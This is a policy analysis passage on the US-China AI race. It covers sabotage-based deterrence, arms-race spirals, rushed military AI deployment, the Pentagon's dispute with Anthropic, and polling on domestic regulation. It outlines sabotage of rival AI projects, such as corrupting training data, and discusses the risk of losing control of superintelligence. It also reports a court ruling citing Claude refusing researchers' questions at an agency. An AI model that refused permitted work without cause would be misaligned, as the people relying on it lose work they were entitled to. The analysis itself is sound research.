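If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a race would be much less dangerous, because a country that can still retaliate has less reason to attack first. Racing would also lose its main benefit, because the winner could not dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The possibility of losing control of the superintelligence would remain. Fearon's argument therefore probably weakens the case for racing more than the case against it.

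A state might still race for a smaller advantage even if world domination were impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "subnuclear" advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's power and communications without disabling its nuclear missiles. Leaders might also wrongly believe that AI could disarm them, and rush to use their weapons in a crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

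Hendrycks and colleagues propose to prevent a race by making it pointless. If one state tried to build superintelligence and dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The proposal's name, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

Sabotage could begin with spying, then move to secret interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data centre would offer limited protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while hackers and disloyal employees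 could still get in.

They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they think China would see by satellite and try to stop. Schmidt's support is notable because the commission he chaired had warned about China. He and his co-authors still want the United States to compete in making chips and drones and in using AI throughout the economy.

Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI rather than let a rival win. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Even 10 percent would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

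Training runs often fail on their own, so a state following the plan can sabotage one without leaving much evidence. That makes retaliation less likely, but a government that blames its own engineers for the failure won't be deterred from trying again. Deterrence works only if each side knows that the other is able and willing to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and want states to make clear how they would respond, but threatening sabotage openly makes it harder to keep the sabotage secret.

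Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise other problems with deterrence. If cybersecurity improves enough to prevent hacking, missiles may be the only threat left, and a state could fire them at the wrong data centre because of bad intelligence. Better algorithms and chips may also make the largest data centres unnecessary, leaving saboteurs without an obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could buy time, but they can't say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

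If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive attack is unlikely, the threat of missile strikes is not very credible and the plan depends mostly on hacking. This would matter little to Hendrycks and colleagues, who think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

### If the less careful country arrives first

The remaining objection to restraint is that a careful country may hand the lead to a reckless one. Take again the leader that is four months ahead and needs six months for safety work. Suppose its superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of causing a global disaster after six months of that work and a 20 percent chance after four. The rival does no safety work, and its superintelligence would have a 50 percent chance.

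If the leader spends six months on safety work, the rival reaches superintelligence first and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the leader proceeds after four months, the chance is 20 percent. So if the rival will not wait, the leader should use its whole lead for safety work and then proceed. Aschenbrenner is right that a lead is valuable here, and anyone who wants the leader to wait longer has to explain what will stop the rival.

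Persuading the rival to wait two months would lower the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 percent, the same reduction as two more months of lead. The leader could also share the results of its safety work. Sharing four months of results might reduce the chance that the rival's system causes disaster from 50 to 20 percent, which would make losing the race less dangerous for everyone.

Rendall and colleagues recommend this kind of sharing and cite a Cold War precedent. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country gained if the other lost control of a bomb. AI is a harder case because a method that makes a system more obedient may also make it more useful to an army, so the leader in the race would have to decide which results it could safely share.

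## How belief in a race can produce one

One country's preparations can make another fear losing, so a government that wrongly believes it is in a race may start one. The models of racing don't include this effect because they treat each side's fear of losing as given.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state makes a mistake. Governments can't be sure of each other's intentions, and most weapons that can repel an attack can also support one, so it is reasonable to worry about a neighbour's build-up even if the neighbour is peaceful.

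The American political scientist Robert Jervis described how a mistake can make the problem worse. In the "spiral model" of his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), each side takes the other's fear for hostility. Applied to military AI, the spiral might go like this:

1. The United States, wanting only to be safe, announces that it must lead in military AI and starts spending.
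2. Chinese leaders see the announcement and the money but not the motive, and infer that they may be in danger.
3. China speeds up its own military AI.
4. American leaders know they mean no harm and assume that Beijing knows it too. Since they don't think China can be afraid, they conclude that it wants to dominate.
5. China's response now looks like proof that the United States was right to start, so it speeds up again.

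The mistake is in the fourth step, and a small calculation shows how much harm it can do. Suppose American officials see a 30 percent chance that China is aggressive. An aggressive China would arm 90 percent of the time, whatever the United States did. If the United States armed first, fear would lead a peaceful China to arm 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, a peaceful China would arm only 20 percent of the time.

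The United States arms, and so does China. That should raise the officials' estimate of the chance that China is aggressive only to about 33 percent, because China would probably have armed whether or not it was aggressive. But officials who forget that their own build-up was frightening will use the 20 percent figure and arrive at 66 percent. If the same thing happens again, they will be 90 percent sure that China is aggressive, though they have learned almost nothing about it.

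In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and preparations for the two look alike. AI may meet both conditions. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect it to favour attackers, for example by helping them invent biological weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A foreign analyst can't tell whether a new data centre will be used for online shopping or military planning.

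Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. The engineer Missy Cummings has shown that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist.

If ignorance is the problem, openness should help. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race to AGI might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's proposal also requires speed and transparency together, but a government hurrying to beat a rival has a reason to keep its progress secret.

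### When restraint invites exploitation

Jervis contrasted the spiral with what he called the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive, takes restraint for weakness and pushes further. The two models recommend opposite policies. A build-up deters an aggressive rival but alarms a frightened one, which reassurance would calm.

Edelman and Miller (2022), two former Pentagon officials, defended the deterrence view in *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control*. They wrote that the United States had taken a "modernization holiday" from renewing its nuclear forces while Russia, China and North Korea had not, and concluded that Americans should discard the idea that restraint produces restraint. Their case is serious, but the holiday may not have looked like restraint to Moscow or Beijing. The United States still had thousands of warheads, and it left the treaty limiting missile defences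 in 2002.

In the worked example, China's response to an American build-up is nearly useless as evidence because a frightened country and an aggressive one both respond. China's behaviour when the United States holds back is much more informative. If China arms anyway, 66 percent becomes the right estimate. But a government has to take some risk to run this test, and the test works only if the rival notices the restraint and believes it is sincere.

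Timing is another clue, since a programme that began before the supposed provocation can't have been a response to it. A country that keeps building long after it could defend itself probably wants more than defence. The best evidence is what leaders told each other in private, but that usually becomes public decades too late to be useful.

### Four fears and what became of them

Fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic project. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists urged the United States to build the bomb because they thought the Nazis were building one, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the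 workers and materials for other weapons.

The Americans couldn't have known this in 1942, and the article concedes that the scientists were right to push ahead given what they knew. Their decision to continue once they did know is harder to defend. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project on grounds of conscience. The others carried on and tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

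By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan, and it had cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944 alone. So correcting a mistaken belief may not stop the programme it started. Germany never responded, so this wasn't a spiral, but the Soviet Union did respond. It stole enough American secrets to test its own bomb in 1949, sooner than it otherwise could have.

The missile gap of the late 1950s came closer to a spiral. The United States hurried to catch up with a Soviet lead that didn't exist. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Army and Navy disputed the alarming estimates at the time, but officials sidelined them and kept the real Soviet numbers secret for years. According to the article, the American rush brought forward the age of long-range missiles, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

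The Soviet buildup that followed fits both the spiral model and the deterrence model. The American force levelled off at 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967. The Soviet force passed that number around 1970 and kept growing until a 1972 agreement froze it at about 1,600. Proponents of the spiral model will say that a humiliated and frightened Soviet Union was catching up, while proponents of deterrence will say that it kept building after the Americans had stopped. The Americans had stopped adding missiles, but by then they were putting several warheads on each one.

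The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most disturbing of these cases. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

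At least some people in the Soviet programme thought they were behind in a race. Ken Alibek, a senior official, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme, and that he changed his mind only when he toured their old sites in December 1991. His account complicates what looks like the deterrence model's strongest evidence, since the United States held back and the Soviet Union exploited it. The American restraint was real, but the treaty had no inspections and the Soviet Union didn't believe the Americans had stopped, which is a warning against relying on promises that nobody can check.

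In the 1930s, by contrast, the threat was real. Germany announced in March 1935 that it had an air force, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Britain began building radar stations and ordered Hurricane and Spitfire fighters, and these helped it survive in 1940. Britain and France also tried reassurance, letting Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in September 1938, but he took Prague six months later. Hitler had set out his plans for conquest in the 1920s, long before Britain rearmed, so British rearmament can't have caused them.

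An exaggerated threat does not always lead to a race. In 1938, British officials overestimated the damage German bombers could do to London, and their fear of bombing made them more willing to concede to Germany.

Belfield and Ruhl chose cases of mistaken fear to make a point about caution, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often such fears are mistaken. They acknowledge that not every sprint for a new weapon is an error. They recommend better intelligence about the rival, which makes sense in either model. It would have shown the Americans that there was no missile gap and also revealed the Soviet laboratories.

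### Washington and Beijing react to each other

Chips are the clearest case of action and reaction between the United States and China. Washington says its export controls are meant to keep advanced AI out of China's army, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold the whole country back. On 2 December 2024 the United States added about 140 Chinese companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. American officials could then cite the ban as evidence that China was a dangerous supplier, much as in the fifth step of the spiral.

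China also put more money into making its own chips. A state fund set up in May 2024 raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but it was the third such fund, after one of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and one of about 204 billion in 2019. China wanted its own chip industry eight years before the October 2022 controls, so the controls probably strengthened that policy but didn't create it.

There is less evidence about how China reacted to the American AI Action Plan of July 2025. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. Transformer reports her account of a meeting there, where a Chinese participant said the plan's opening claim about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

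This is an anecdote from one unnamed speaker, relayed by Sacks and then a journalist, and a Chinese person talking to an American visitor has a reason to blame Washington. It is still believable, because a Chinese official who wants to delay a release has to explain why China should wait while the Americans are promising to win. But the people arguing for guardrails evidently didn't lose altogether, since the Party's own journal warned of an intelligence explosion the following year.

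David Sacks took DeepSeek's release of R1 as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Josh Hawley thought it showed the need for a much harder break with China, and on 29 January 2025, nine days after the release, he introduced a bill to cut off almost all AI trade and research with the country. They wanted very different policies, but both treated a Chinese company's product as a hostile move by the Chinese state, even though DeepSeek had given the model away.

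The Pentagon's budget request for AI also grew, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Transformer must be counting more narrowly than Bloomberg Government, which put AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020. Companies that sell to the Pentagon encouraged the increase. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

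That history suggests an explanation other than a spiral. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to sell exaggerated a foreign threat. Such a group can keep a build-up going even if the rival does nothing. AI also became much more useful between 2021 and 2024, which gave the Pentagon a simpler reason to spend more on it.

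The two governments have not moved steadily towards confrontation either. Washington has tightened its chip controls but has also loosened them more than once, and the two presidents met three times in 2026. There is fairly good evidence of a trade spiral over chips, but for AGI there is only the worry, shared by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and many later critics, that talk of a race could start a spiral.

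### The armed forces

A spiral would do the most harm in military AI. Armies keep their systems secret, so rivals assume the worst. A commander with faster automated decisions may also win before the enemy can react. Each side therefore has a reason to deploy early and to take people out of decisions they would slow down.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary), signed an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) in which he tells the department's leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what its designers and users intend. His claim is close to the last premise of the speed-first argument, that being first adds more security than haste removes, but he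 presents it as an order rather than a conclusion.

The practical instructions are more revealing than the slogan:

- The armed forces should have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a main criterion in choosing suppliers.
- Testing and certification appear in a list of "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
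- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- The main projects must report monthly on how fast they deploy. The memorandum also orders measures of use and of effect on missions, but none specifically of accidents or errors.

Hegseth calls military AI a "race" and an "arms race" but names no rival country. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* is no more specific. It justifies speed by saying that adversaries are "investing heavily to erode our advantage". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Navy has adopted the same judgement about speed and alignment. It also reports that daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Many use it for office work, but its uses extend to planning and combat operations.

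Chinese texts describe the same competition. China's defence white paper of July 2019 accuses the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority. It says that war is moving towards "intelligent" warfare, and that China's forces lag far behind the world's best and risk a technological generation gap. In October 2022 Xi told the Party congress that China would develop unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities faster. A Chinese position paper written for the United Nations in December 2021 is more cautious in tone and asks states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

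None of these Chinese texts contains a sentence like Hegseth's about alignment. That isn't strong evidence that the Chinese army is more careful, because it publishes much less about how it decides that a system is ready. The white paper is better evidence for the spiral's second step. Beijing was already citing American ambitions as a reason to modernise seven years before Hegseth's memorandum, though it would have an interest in saying so even if it had ambitions of its own.

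### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also required officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, so that a supplier could not forbid uses the law allows. Anthropic had already refused to drop two such restrictions. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the company would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

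The dispute became public in February 2026. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the department keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work. Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally, and found that it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Fortune, 2026).

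A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its reasons were mainly about reliability. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges thought this fear was reasonable. They held that a company could be a risk without intending harm.

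The department's concern is reasonable, since no army wants a weapon that may not fire. But commanders can plan around a contract that rules out a use in advance, unlike a sudden refusal in battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the department kept using its model after the designation.

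Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposes the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

Very little in this dispute concerns China directly. A ban on the mass surveillance of Americans can't make the United States lose a lead in weapons, but the limit on autonomous weapons could, if such weapons prove decisive and no other company will supply the software. The dispute is more likely to affect other suppliers, which have now seen what may happen to a company that keeps a limit. If they drop their own limits, a Chinese planner has one fewer reason to think that American forces will keep people in charge of their weapons.

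### Haste and the time to decide

A 30-day deadline reduces what testers can learn. Suppose they can run 50 realistic trials of a new model a day. If they see no failures in 60 days, or 3,000 trials, they can be about 95 percent confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If they see none in 30 days, or 1,500 trials, they can be equally confident only that it fails less than once in 500. If commanders then relied on the model for 10,000 judgements in the first days of a war, they would have to allow for 20 errors instead of 10.

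The developer will have tested the model before its release, but probably not on the department's data or against an enemy trying to deceive it. Rendall and colleagues note that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced models. Hegseth would answer that soldiers find faults faster by using a system and reporting back within days. That is sensible for software that drafts supply orders, but with a system that recommends targets, soldiers may discover a fault by firing at the wrong target.

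In a crisis, an error can set off the spiral in minutes. Suppose an American system misclassifies a Chinese exercise as an attack and puts nearby forces on alert. A Chinese system detects this and recommends putting Chinese forces on alert too, which the American system treats as confirmation of an attack. Diplomats have months to find out what happened in a slower spiral, but here an officer may have to overrule a system without knowing what triggered its warning.

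On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. The political scientist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, similarly thinks that during the Cuban missile crisis an AI system that assumed perfectly rational opponents might have made mistakes that the officials avoided. People also panic and misjudge, and a good AI system might have noticed the sunlight. But Petrov's reasoning was useful only because he had a few minutes to think and the authority to act on his judgment.

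The United States and China have agreed on one limit. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. As a precedent for automation, they mention the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, though, it left the last step to officers in a bunker.

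The 2024 Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still have five minutes to decide, relying on a warning from one AI system and a list of options ranked by another. The statement also does not apply to conventional weapons, so an AI system could choose a Chinese command post as a target for an ordinary missile without violating it, even if China also used that post to control its nuclear forces. The promise that Bessent described in November 2026 is broader, covering any major military decision that uses AI, but the governments have not said which decisions are major.

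## How race claims affect the willingness to regulate at home

Critics say that talk of a race makes governments less willing to regulate their own AI companies. They may mean that companies use the race to argue against rules, that the argument changes people's minds, or that it changes the law. Each claim needs separate evidence, because lobbyists can repeat an argument for years without convincing anybody, and an argument that most voters reject can still decide a policy if it convinces the president.

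### How companies use the claim

American technology companies were already citing competition with China to argue against regulation in 2018. That year, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the data of millions of users. According to Transformer, he warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, later reported that companies and security officials were using the "AI race" to argue against antitrust and privacy rules. It also noted that the claim helps AI companies win government patronage, so a company can use it to seek both fewer rules and more public money.

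In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives about the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

The White House asked for public comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI's reply mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal, according to Transformer. One proposal was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. A developer with less data may build a worse model, which could matter in competition with China, but OpenAI would save money under looser copyright rules even if China had no AI companies. Google was less specific, describing a "global AI competition" in which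 "policy decisions will determine the outcome", as quoted by Abiri.

Groups that spend money on elections also make this claim. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race with China.

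The main study of this lobbying is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It is a history of how technology companies used claims about competition with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Lu's article for Transformer, which draws on the paper, compares what companies said with what they wanted, and tracks their donations and the former employees who went into government.

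This method can show who made the claim and who stood to gain, but not what the government would have done without it. It also tends to collect documents that mention China, which can make the claim look more central than it was. Lu discloses a possible conflict of interest, since Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two of the organisations that the article says influenced Biden's export controls. Still, the advertisements and submissions are public, and there is little doubt that companies use the race to argue against regulation.

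### Using China to argue for controls

Some companies use the race to argue for regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for tighter export controls on chips, arguing that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, replies that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Their positions fit their interests fairly well. Nvidia loses customers because of the controls, while Anthropic buys computing power and would benefit if its Chinese competitors had less of it. That doesn't make either argument wrong, but their disagreement shows that people who believe in a race can still disagree about regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg's August 2026 call for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A politician who agrees with him could vote against a testing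 law and for a ban on chip exports.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The outcomes of bills on which companies have invoked China suggest that she was exaggerating.

### Experiments on whether the claim persuades

The best way to find out whether race talk changes minds is to divide people at random, expose one group to it, and ask both groups the same questions. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did something close to this in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles:

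- a National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if it worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it meant giving up some advantages. The official's call to stay ahead made little difference to either answer. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing support for more military investment by 27 percent.

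This result is weak evidence about race claims because the comparison group had also read that a race was beginning. The official may have failed to persuade people because the introduction had already persuaded them. Musk's article also worked when Hawking's did not, which is odd because both warned of the same war. Three articles and two questions made six tests. If none of the articles had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. Also, neither question was about safety rules for American companies.

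America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked about domestic policy more directly. At first, 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent. If nobody moved in the other direction, about a quarter of those who had wanted limits stopped supporting them.

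That is a large change for a few survey questions to produce, and it is the best evidence that the claim can persuade people. But every respondent heard about the Chinese threat, so there was no comparison group. Some may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that they should. Respondents also heard the case for speed without a rebuttal, which rarely happens in a real campaign. The effect is therefore probably smaller outside the survey. Even in the survey, limits remained more popular than speed.

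Legislators might respond differently from the public. In an experiment, the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. A vivid story about China might therefore help a lobbyist get a meeting, but the experiment measured interest in the emails, not votes on bills.

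### Polls that make people choose

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be "a top national priority". But in the questions it reports, respondents weren't asked what they would give up to win, so someone who rated leadership at 10 might also rate safety at 10.

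*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group associated with Eric Schmidt. Eighty percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Seventy-nine percent also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 79 and 80 add up to 159, at least 59 percent must hold both views.

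Abiri says that the Regulation Sacrifice persists partly because the public is "primed to see competition everywhere". Gallup's results partly support this explanation. Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, but very few thought the government should reduce safety rules.

Gallup's question about speed didn't mention China, but a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters did. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach to manage risks, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. When Fox News instead asked voters in May 2026 to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, 80 percent put the public interest first and 19 percent chose innovation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent,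 rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

| Poll | Reason given for speed | Prefer rules or caution | Prefer speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | None | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 (Balara) | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | None | 66% | 19% |
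| America's New Majority Project, second answer | The threat of Chinese leadership | 50% | 33% |

Support for speed was no higher in the Fox News polls when the stated reason was China than when it was innovation, though the cautious option also changed and the polls were five months apart. Gallup's 9 percent is lower than either Fox News figure, but much of the gap may be because 11 percent of Gallup's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the Fox News polls chose a side.

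The wording of these questions also favours caution. Few people would say they oppose managing risks or protecting the public interest. Respondents were not told how much slower development would be, so a person could answer with a delay of two weeks in mind.

In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked a question closer to the choice that supporters of speed describe. It asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would prefer stricter AI rules even if this could mean giving up America's lead to China. A majority said yes, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the company had found that most voters also supported slowing down China's AI. Voters who want both can support export controls and safety rules, much as Anthropic does.

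Party differences also suggest that wanting the United States to lead in AI does not make people strongly oppose regulation. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead. Yet AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that Republicans were only 5 points less likely than Democrats to prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation, at 77 percent and 82 percent.

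The AI Policy Institute supports AI safety measures, and the wording of its question probably raised the figures. The standards in the question would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the alternative put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which is not the argument Senator Cruz or David Sacks makes for speed. Still, support for oversight was at least 59 percent in all eight versions of the question. The lowest figure was for national security testing of the most capable models, while 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release. So describing a rule as a national security measure didn't obviously make it more popular.

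People's views about who is ahead seem much less settled. Pew found in June 2026 that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was. TechNet (2025), a technology trade association, had found nearly the opposite the previous November, when 48 percent said the United States led the race and 25 percent said China did. Opinion may have changed in those seven months, but TechNet surveyed registered voters and asked about using AI as well as developing it. At least a quarter of people in both polls were unsure, so a campaign warning that the United States is about to lose its lead has to reach many people who don't know whether it is ahead.

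Concern about China may also have little to do with AI. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in it, but were no more or less worried about China leading. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. If talk of winning the AI race made people hostile to regulation, support in the United States and China would probably be among the lowest. However, the researchers didn't test race claims, and the countries differ in many other ways.

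### The moratorium and the state laws

The race claim faced a political test in 2025. On 22 May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it hours before passing the bill (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

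Abiri treats the moratorium as the fullest expression of the Regulation Sacrifice, which he describes as a dominant way of making policy. The moratorium's defeat suggests the idea is less dominant in Congress than he thinks. But neither vote reliably shows what members believed about China. The House passed the whole bill by a single vote, and members who wanted the tax cuts had to accept the moratorium too. The Senate's margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

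Opponents also found child safety a better subject than China. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, published a poll during the dispute in which 86 percent of voters preferred an approach focused on protecting children, while only 7 percent preferred to avoid regulation for the sake of growth and innovation (Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). The choice offered to voters was hardly neutral, but child safety was a real weakness for the moratorium. The measure would have blocked state laws about chatbots for teenagers along with laws about frontier models, and it is hard to explain why beating China requires blocking the chatbot laws.

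California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as the bill's opponents had urged, but his veto message didn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Talk of China may have helped to produce the weaker law, and so may ordinary concern for an industry that employs many Californians and pays a lot of tax. Newsom's veto message gives more support to the second explanation, since it praised the state's AI companies.

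New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois had banned companies from offering AI therapy that August. The Illinois law is a weak test of whether race claims deter regulation, because a ban on AI therapy couldn't plausibly make the United States lose to China. The New York law is a better test because it applies to the frontier developers said to be in the race, and it still passed. But all three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, so these laws don't show what would happen in a state whose leaders trust Trump's account of the race.

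### Decisions at the White House

A president can act on the race claim without persuading Congress or the public. After Republican leaders failed to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order against those laws on 11 December 2025. It directs the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatens some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still wanted Congress to act. The AI Policy Institute reports that in June 2026 federal proposals still differed on whether states should keep their authority to regulate AI.

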